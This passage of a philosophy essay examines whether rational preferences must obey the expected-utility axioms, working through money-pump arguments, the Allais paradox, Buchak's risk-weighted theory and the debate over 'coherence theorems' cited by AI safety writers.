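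*Back to Bentham?* gives the most precise account of what such a judge would do, since Kahneman and colleagues evaluate an experience from no particular point in time. In Omega's case, the judge would arrive at −800 and choose the slaps. But this judge cares only about how each moment feels, and weights every moment equally, whenever it occurs. A person who cares about other things, such as what the money could do for their children, has no obvious reason to defer to the judge.

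A defender of The_Duck can say that the preference before the torture should govern the choice because that is when the person has to choose. The earlier self doesn't have to be wiser than the later ones. The person can give as much weight as they like to the fact that they will scream for it to stop and later be delighted. The defender can also accept everything the experiments show about faulty memories. The students who thought the longer trial hurt less had a false belief, and The_Duck never said that people can't be wrong about facts. Someone who has the facts right still has to choose a value for w, because neither the axioms nor the experiments determine it.

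This defence is strong when the person can carry out their decision. Suppose Omega let people leave hell whenever they wanted, if they gave up the money. Someone who chose hell and left after a day would get −1,000 and no riches, which is worse than the slaps by every rule that counts the pain and no better by the rules that ignore it. Anyone who expects to leave early should therefore take the slaps, even if they would prefer to go through with the torture. In Metus's version nobody can leave, so the person who chooses can force the decision on the person who suffers it.

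Pentashagon would object to this. The_Duck told people they may prefer the hell if they want, which is much easier to accept if they are the ones who will be in it. If the person in hell is someone else, or even partly someone else, they are choosing for someone who can't refuse and will never be compensated. A defender of The_Duck can reply that we make decisions for our later selves all the time, as when someone takes up smoking or signs a mortgage, and that those selves are still us. But this reply assumes that the tortured person is the same person who made the choice, and a preference can't make that true.

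## Whether rational preferences must obey the axioms

Someone who has decided how bad torture-then-riches would be, including the forgotten pain, must still decide what risks of it to take. With The_Duck's method, they can work this out from a few break-even chances, but only if their preferences obey the axioms. So it matters whether breaking an axiom is a mistake or just means having preferences the theory doesn't cover.

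The best-known argument that violating the axioms is a mistake is the money pump, a series of trades like the one that left Maurice with his original mountaineering ticket and less money. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) tries to build a pump for each axiom. He insists that the victim must know every offer in advance, because losing money to someone who knows more than you do needn't be irrational. He thinks the argument works for three of the axioms and almost works for continuity.

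### Transitivity and the dean's contracts

In Gustafsson's example, a dean in 1955 has three contracts for a job candidate. A is a full professorship at $5,000, B is an associate professorship at $5,500, and C is an assistant professorship at $6,000. The candidate prefers A to B and B to C, because each step up in rank costs only $500. But the candidate prefers C to A, because C pays so much more.

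The candidate starts with contract A and pays the dean $20 to swap it for C, another $20 to swap C for B, and $20 more to swap B for A. The candidate now has the original contract and is $60 poorer.

A candidate who knows there will be exactly three offers can avoid this by reasoning backwards. They would accept the third offer, so accepting the second would lead them back to A with $60 gone. They would rather stop at C, so they accept the first offer and refuse the second. They have paid $20 for a contract they prefer to the one they had, and nobody has exploited them.

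Gustafsson therefore changes the offers. The dean now proposes the following deals, and accepting any of them ends the negotiation.

| Offer | If the candidate accepts | If the candidate refuses |
|---|---|---|
| First | Keeps A but pays $20 | Hears the second offer |
| Second | Gets B | Hears the third offer |
| Third | Gets C | Keeps A |

At the third offer the candidate would take C, which they prefer to A. The second offer is therefore a choice between B and C, and they would take B. That makes the first offer a choice between B and A with $20 less. If $20 is too little to change their preference for A over B, they pay it. They could have kept A for nothing by refusing every offer. *Money-Pump Arguments* describes a longer version in which the victim pays over $1,000,000, provided that getting poorer doesn't change their preferences between the contracts.

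Earlier pumps of this kind relied on the assumption that people who had already chosen irrationally would still trust themselves to choose rationally later. *A Simpler More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* avoids this assumption by using offers where each recommended choice ends the trading, as in the table.

The candidate might try to escape by planning to refuse every offer and sticking to the plan. Gustafsson replies that at the third offer they would have to choose A while preferring C, just to follow a plan that no longer serves any purpose. If making the plan causes them to prefer A, they have given up the cycle, which the argument was meant to show they should do. They might also value keeping to their plans for its own sake, but Gustafsson thinks this is irrational because having adopted a plan is not in itself a reason to follow it.

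This last reply depends on judging a preference by its content, which Gustafsson acknowledges is a departure from a purely formal theory of rationality. Like Broome, he also counts two outcomes as the same if reason requires indifference between them. A permissivist can't accept either step, but can still use the pump against a candidate who admits they don't care about plans or about which offers they turned down. Most people would probably admit this about a job contract.

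*On money pumps* gives another reason for caution by proving that behaviour can violate all the standard consistency assumptions and still be invulnerable to money pumps. The paper needs further conditions to derive a consistent ranking from people's choices.

Preferences can also be intransitive without forming a cycle. Suppose someone can't taste the difference between one and two lumps of sugar in coffee, or between two and three, but can tell one from three and prefers three. If they care only about taste, they are indifferent in the first two cases but not the third. They would not pay for any offer in the dean's scheme. Gustafsson turns their preferences into a cycle with gambles on three possible events.

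| Gamble | First event | Second event | Third event |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 3 lumps | 1 lump | 2 lumps |
| Y | 1 lump | 2 lumps | 3 lumps |
| Z | 2 lumps | 3 lumps | 1 lump |

X gives a better coffee than Y in the first event and one just as good in the other two, so the drinker should prefer X to Y. Likewise, they should prefer Y to Z because of the third event, and Z to X because of the second. The dean can then exploit them. The argument assumes that a gamble is better if it is better in one possible event and at least as good in the others, which is hard to deny. The dean can exploit someone with a strict cycle, like the candidate, even without this assumption.

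### Completeness and small improvements

In 1962 the economist Robert Aumann called completeness "perhaps the most questionable" of the axioms, as *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) notes. The usual objection is that a small improvement can fail to settle a choice, like the extra $500 in Wedgwood's example of the army and the church. In *Share the Sugar*, Tarsney, Lederman and Spears (2024) describe Patricia, who could become an artist, with creative freedom, or a banker, with financial security and regular travel. She prefers neither career, and still prefers neither when being an artist comes with an extra $1,000. If she were indifferent, the extra money would settle the choice, so her preferences are incomplete.

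One could reply that Patricia has a preference but hasn't discovered it, or that it is indeterminate which of several complete rankings is hers. *Money Pumps, Incompleteness, and Indeterminacy* discusses a similar choice between playing the clarinet and practising law, and argues that the difference between incomplete and indeterminate preferences is crucial to the money pump for transitivity.

Gustafsson also answers Wedgwood's complaint that a finite mind can't hold infinitely many preferences. He takes a preference to be a disposition to rank two options in a certain way when comparing them. Similarly, a calculator can work out sums without storing all the answers. This makes completeness possible for a finite mind, but it doesn't help Patricia, who has compared the two careers and still can't rank them.

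As in Wedgwood's example, we can describe her with a set of utility functions, and she has a preference only when they all agree. The same method works for someone who can't put an exact number on torture-then-riches. Suppose the status quo is worth 0 and slaps with money are worth 1, but torture-then-riches could be worth anything from −150 to −50. Omega offers a lottery that yields torture-then-riches with some small probability, and slaps with money otherwise.

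| Chance of torture-then-riches | Expected utility at −150 | Expected utility at −50 | Verdict against the status quo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.245 | 0.745 | Accept |
| 1% | −0.51 | 0.49 | None |
| 3% | −3.53 | −0.53 | Refuse |

The person should accept if the chance of torture is below 1/151, or about 0.66%, and refuse if it is above 1/51, or about 1.96%. Between these limits, the functions disagree and don't settle the choice. A small improvement doesn't resolve the disagreement. If Omega adds enough money to make the slaps worth 1.1, the expected utility of the 1% lottery still ranges from −0.41 to 0.59. The_Duck's figure of −100 would narrowly favor refusing the original 1% lottery, but this person has no reason to pick that figure over −95, which would favor accepting it.

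A person can therefore give up completeness without giving up expected utility altogether. They still get firm advice about most risks and are free to choose within a narrow range.

Tarsney and his co-authors object to incompleteness without using a money pump. Suppose a fair coin will decide the careers of two people, and that a slightly improved artist's life is still neither better nor worse than a banker's.

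| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| First lottery | One artist, one banker | The same careers, swapped |
| Second lottery | Two improved artists | Two bankers |

Each person has an even chance of either career in both lotteries, but the artist's life is slightly better in the second, so the second lottery seems better for both of them. Yet it is strange for it to be better when none of its possible results is better than any possible result of the first. A result with two improved artists is neither better nor worse than one with an artist and a banker, and the same is true of a result with two bankers.

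Tarsney and colleagues think that defenders of incompleteness should probably accept this strange result. Anyone who uses sets of utility functions has to accept it. Suppose an artist's life is worth 10 and an improved one 11, while a banker's life is worth 20 on one function and 0 on the other. If we add up the two people's utilities, the second lottery beats the first by an average of 31 to 30 on one function and 11 to 10 on the other. It wins on both because a high value for banking raises both lotteries' averages equally, although the two functions rank the possible results in opposite orders. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* proves more generally that if preferences are incomplete over a rich enough range of options, they can't satisfy both independence and the rule that a better lottery must have some better possible outcome. This is a real drawback of incompleteness,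 though the functions at least show where the extra value comes from.

### The egg and the wedding album

In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley imagines someone who can't rank a Fabergé egg against a long-lost wedding album, even if we add a dollar to one of them. If this person owns the egg, they might swap it for the album, since they don't prefer the egg. They might then swap the album for the egg minus a dollar, since they don't prefer the album to that either, and end up with the egg they started with and one dollar less.

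But they don't have to make the second swap. Thornley suggests a policy of never choosing anything they like less than an option they have already turned down. After giving up the egg, they would refuse a swap that returned it but cost them a dollar. He proves that if their strict preferences are transitive and they can foresee the offers and their own later choices, this policy never requires them to act against a preference.

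Gustafsson had anticipated that this simple pump wouldn't force anyone to lose money, and designed a longer one.

| Offer | If the owner accepts | If the owner refuses |
|---|---|---|
| First | Egg, minus $1 | Hears the second offer |
| Second | Egg, minus $2 | Hears the third offer |
| Third | Album | Hears the fourth offer |
| Fourth | Egg | Album, minus $1 |

At the fourth offer, the owner could reasonably choose either result. Refusing the third offer could therefore leave them with the album minus $1, and couldn't get them anything they prefer to the album, so they should accept it. The second offer is then a choice between the album and the egg minus $2, and again they might choose either. Refusing the first offer could therefore leave them with the egg minus $2, and couldn't get them anything they prefer to the egg minus $1. Gustafsson concludes that they should pay the dollar, although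 they could have kept the egg for free.

This reasoning assumes that the owner must guard against their own later choices. On Thornley's policy, someone who has refused to pay $1 won't then pay $2, so they can safely refuse the first offer. Gustafsson would say that the earlier refusal is a sunk cost and shouldn't affect what they do next. That is a good objection to the professor who refuses contract C while preferring it, but it is much weaker here because the owner has no preference between the album and the egg minus $2. They have to choose somehow, and a rule that prevents losses is at least as sensible as tossing a coin.

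A more serious worry is that the policy might make the owner's preferences complete in practice. Suppose they own the album and turn down the egg plus a dollar. If they follow the policy for life, they can never again choose the plain egg, even over the album. As refusals accumulate, an observer may find it harder to tell the owner from someone with a complete ranking. But that ranking would depend on the order in which the offers arrived. Nobody could have measured it beforehand, and the owner could not have used it to make their first choice. Money pumps therefore give little reason to require that the preferences people start with be complete.

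### Continuity and a torture that nothing outweighs

Someone violates continuity if they prefer the prize to the status quo but wouldn't accept even the smallest chance of torture followed by riches to get it. Someone who always picks the option with the best worst outcome also violates continuity.

We can't represent this person by giving torture-then-riches a very low number. If the status quo is worth 0, the prize 2 and torture-then-riches −K, they must prefer a lottery between the prize and torture-then-riches to the status quo whenever the chance of torture is below 2/(K + 2). Even if K is a trillion, they would have to accept a one-in-a-trillion chance of torture. Minus infinity doesn't work either, because 1% and 99% chances of torture would both have an expected utility of minus infinity, and the person surely prefers the smaller risk.

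*Pairs* of numbers can represent these preferences. The first number is minus the chance of torture, and the second is the expected utility of everything else. We compare options by the first number and use the second only to break a tie. Philosophers call this *lexical priority* because dictionaries order words the same way, using the second letter only when the first letters match.

| Option | First number | Second number |
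|---|---|---|
| Slaps with money | 0 | 1 |
| Status quo | 0 | 0 |
| One-in-a-billion chance of torture-then-riches, otherwise the prize | −0.000000001 | Just under 2 |
| 1% chance of torture-then-riches, otherwise the prize | −0.01 | 1.98 |
| Torture-then-riches | −1 | 0 |

The options are in order from best to worst. A person with this ranking satisfies completeness, transitivity and independence.

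Single numbers couldn't replace these pairs, even if we gave up averaging and only wanted to get the ranking right. For each chance of torture below 1, there is one lottery that otherwise gives the prize and another that otherwise gives the status quo. The person prefers the first, so its number must be higher, which leaves a gap between the two numbers. The gaps for different chances of torture can't overlap, because any lottery with a lower chance of torture ranks above any lottery with a higher one. Every gap contains at least one fraction, so each chance of torture would have a fraction of its own. This is impossible, because there are more real numbers between 0 and 1 than there are fractions.

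The view has drastic implications for everyday life. Someone's chance of being kidnapped and tortured might change by one in a trillion if they go out to buy bread. Two courses of action almost never carry exactly the same risk of torture, so the second number would hardly ever matter. The person would have to organise their life around tiny differences in that risk, and would give up any amount of money, friendship or pleasure for the slightest reduction.

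They could avoid this by ignoring risks below some limit, such as one in a million. But 10,000 independent risks of that size add up to a risk of about 1%, which they say they would never accept. Whether they should go out would then depend on whether they considered each trip separately or all together.

Gustafsson argues that someone who violates continuity will pay a fixed sum to remove a risk, however small, so an exploiter could collect the money in return for almost nothing. But the buyer gets something they value, and Gustafsson admits that an infinite difference in preference might justify paying. He also cites a rule that satisfies the other three axioms, violates continuity and never leads to a sure loss. Everyday behavior is a better reason to doubt that anyone has lexical preferences about torture. Most people who say that no riches could outweigh torture still go out to buy bread,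 which carries a tiny risk of it. This is evidence about what they prefer, but it doesn't show that the preferences they claim to have would be irrational.

### Independence and the Allais choices

The French economist Maurice Allais devised the most famous challenge to independence in the early 1950s. In it, people compare the first gamble below with the second, and the third with the fourth. Each gamble depends on a draw from 100 numbered tickets.

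| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First gamble | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Second gamble | Nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
| Third gamble | $1 million | $1 million | Nothing |
| Fourth gamble | Nothing | $5 million | Nothing |

Many people prefer the first gamble to the second, because it makes them a millionaire for certain. They also prefer the fourth to the third, because an extra 1% chance of winning seems less important than a much bigger prize. No utility function fits both preferences. Writing u(1) for the utility of $1 million, u(5) for $5 million and u(0) for nothing, the first preference requires that

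u(1) > 0.10·u(5) + 0.89·u(1) + 0.01·u(0),

and subtracting 0.89·u(1) from both sides leaves

0.11·u(1) > 0.10·u(5) + 0.01·u(0).

The second preference requires that

0.10·u(5) + 0.90·u(0) > 0.11·u(1) + 0.89·u(0),

and subtracting 0.89·u(0) from both sides leaves

0.10·u(5) + 0.01·u(0) > 0.11·u(1),

which contradicts the first result.

Savage had both preferences when he first considered a version of the problem with different prizes. In *The Foundations of Statistics*, he explained that he changed his mind after laying out the tickets as above. If one of tickets 12 to 100 comes up, both gambles in a pair pay the same. On the other 11 tickets, the first gamble is the same as the third, and the second is the same as the fourth. Savage still preferred the million for certain, so he decided he should prefer the third gamble to the fourth, and that his original preference between them had been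 an error.

Buchak thinks people with the Allais preferences may not have made any error. A person choosing a gamble has to decide how much it matters to do well in the worst case compared with the best, and looking at one ticket at a time leaves this out. In the first pair, ticket 1 is all that keeps the riskier gamble from guaranteeing a fortune. In the second pair, the person will probably get nothing anyway, so the same ticket matters much less to the gamble as a whole.

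Her theory allows both preferences. Suppose that nothing has a utility of 0, $1 million a utility of 1 and $5 million a utility of 2, and that the person squares the chance of doing better, as in the earlier examples. The first gamble is worth 1 and the second is worth 0.99² + 0.10² = 0.9901. The third is worth 0.11² = 0.0121 and the fourth is worth 0.10² × 2 = 0.02. So the person prefers the first gamble to the second and the fourth to the third. An expected-utility maximiser with the same utilities would choose the second gamble over the first, by 1.09 to 1. We also don't have to redescribe "nothing" as "nothing, after giving up a certain million", which would bring back the problem of deciding which differences people may care about.

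Gustafsson has a money pump for these preferences too. Suppose a fair coin will determine which gamble someone gets, and they know that a trader will then offer them a swap.

| Coin | The person's gamble | What the trader offers for $2 |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | Third gamble | Fourth gamble |
| Tails | Second gamble | First gamble |

After the toss, they would pay $2 for either swap. Before the toss, the trader offers to leave them alone for $1. If they refuse, they will end up with an even chance of the fourth gamble or the first, minus $2. Apart from the $2, that is a 5% chance of $5 million, a 50% chance of $1 million and a 45% chance of nothing. An even chance of the third gamble or the second gives exactly the same chances, so the swaps would cost them $2 and gain them nothing. They therefore pay the trader $1 to go away. If they had been able to refuse every offer, they would have paid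 nothing.

The pump depends on the idea that after the coin has landed, people should consider only what can still happen. Someone who still judged the whole arrangement, including the side of the coin that didn't come up, would see that the swaps were pointless and refuse them. It would be odd to do this with a guaranteed million on offer, since the other side can no longer affect them. But people who consider only what is left aren't obviously irrational when they pay $1 beforehand, because they know they will soon look at the gambles differently and are paying to prevent the consequences. The pump shows that the Allais preferences can cost money. Whether that makes them irrational depends on whether avoiding such costs matters more than being able to give extra weight to the worst case, and Buchak's defenders can reasonably say that it doesn't.

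*Money pumps for agents who are ambiguity-averse or ambiguity-seeking* (Elga and Gustafsson, 2026) extends this kind of argument to people who dislike betting when they don't know the odds. Suppose a woman can bet on different events for the same prize. She would rather bet that a fair coin lands heads than that there is life on other planets, and she would rather bet that the coin lands tails than that there is no such life. Before the bets pay out, she will learn whether the two facts match, meaning that the coin lands heads and there is life, or it lands tails and there isn't.

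If they match, the bets on heads and on life win or lose together, as do the bets on tails and on "no life", so she loses both of her original preferences. If they don't match, heads wins exactly when "no life" does, and tails wins exactly when life does. If she would then still prefer heads to life, she must also prefer "no life" to tails, the reverse of her original preference. If she wouldn't, she has lost her original preference for heads over life. Either way, she has a preference now that she knows she will lose whatever she learns. A trader can exploit this by charging her to keep a bet that she could have kept for free.

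The proof assumes that once she has learned something, she compares bets only by what they pay in the cases that are still possible. It doesn't assume Savage's sure-thing principle, which people like her already reject. Elga and Gustafsson point out that many theories that reject Savage's principle, including Buchak's, are compatible with the proof's assumption. The argument is therefore stronger than one that assumes independence, although it applies only to people whose preferences are complete and transitive.

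### Are there coherence theorems?

These arguments all rest on assumptions that someone might reject. Yet for years, writers on AI safety claimed that mathematics had settled the matter, on the strength of "coherence theorems". Thornley looked up the theorems they cited and found that none of them proves what these writers claimed, that any agent who can't be represented as maximising expected utility is liable to follow a *dominated strategy*. Such a strategy is worse than an available alternative in some way the agent cares about and better in none. The writers had inferred that sufficiently advanced AI systems would avoid dominated strategies and so would maximise expected utility.

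| Result | What it shows | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern, Savage, and Bolker and Jeffrey | Preferences that obey certain axioms fit an expected-utility function | Any mention of dominated strategies |
| Dutch book arguments | People whose degrees of belief break the laws of probability will accept bets that guarantee a loss | Any limit on preferences |
| Cox's theorem | Degrees of belief that meet certain conditions work like probabilities | Any mention of preferences or losses |
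| Complete class theorem | An undominated policy maximises expected utility for some assignment of probabilities | An argument for completeness and transitivity, which it assumes |

One commenter replied that theorems always have assumptions, and offered a small coherence theorem of their own. Suppose an agent would pay a certain amount to move from any possible world to any other, and no series of moves that ends where it started has a positive total price. If the agent would pay to move from one world to a second, and from the second to a third, it must require payment to move from the third back to the first, because otherwise the three moves would form a money pump.

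Thornley agreed this was a theorem but said it only rules out cycles. It also assumes that the agent can put a price on every move, which presupposes completeness. By the end of the exchange, the two agreed about the mathematics and disagreed mainly about whether earlier writers had made an error or just left an assumption unstated. *Let's look for coherence theorems* later stated the disputed claim more precisely and proved that it is false in general. In *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem*, johnswentworth (2024) proved a positive result for a simple setting in which each action determines what happens next and the agent cares only about the final state. Because this setting has no uncertainty, the result can't show whether we should obey independence or continuity, which are both about lotteries.

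Thornley is right that no theorem takes us from avoiding losses to maximising expected utility without further assumptions. He also suspects that if the pump for completeness fails, pumps can't establish any of the other axioms, because Gustafsson's arguments for them assume completeness. This goes too far, because Gustafsson needs completeness to defend the axioms in full but not for his pumps against the candidate's cycle and the Allais preferences. People with incomplete preferences can still lose money in these ways.

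### Whether a loss is a reason to change

Even a money pump that works might not persuade its victim that anything is wrong with their preferences. Suppose someone is indifferent between an apple and $1, and also between an apple and $2. They could swap $2 for an apple and then the apple for $1 without minding either trade. They would have lost a dollar, but each step was fine by their own standards, so it is unclear why they should give more weight to the loss than to the trades that produced it.

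The candidate could say something similar. They start with contract A, and they prefer C to A, B to C, and A minus $20 to B, so a chain of their preferences leads from A to the same contract with $20 less. Each preference seems to count in favour of the result.

A candidate who rejects transitivity can't use this defence. To conclude from the chain that A minus $20 is better than A, they would have to assume that a series of improvements is an improvement overall, which is what transitivity says. Without that assumption, the chain doesn't show how its two ends compare. The candidate does directly prefer A to A minus $20, which gives them at least one reason to regret paying, and none of their other preferences directly favours ending up with A minus $20 instead of A.

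That reason doesn't tell them which preference to give up. They could decide that salary matters less than they thought and keep A, or that it matters more and take C. They might also keep all three preferences and avoid deans who could exploit them. Most people who notice a cycle in their preferences reconsider and find that they formed one carelessly, by thinking about rank in one comparison and money in the next. The pump is useful to them because it helps them find that mistake. A candidate who reconsiders and still holds all three preferences has learned how much money the cycle could cost, but may never meet anyone who can exploit it.
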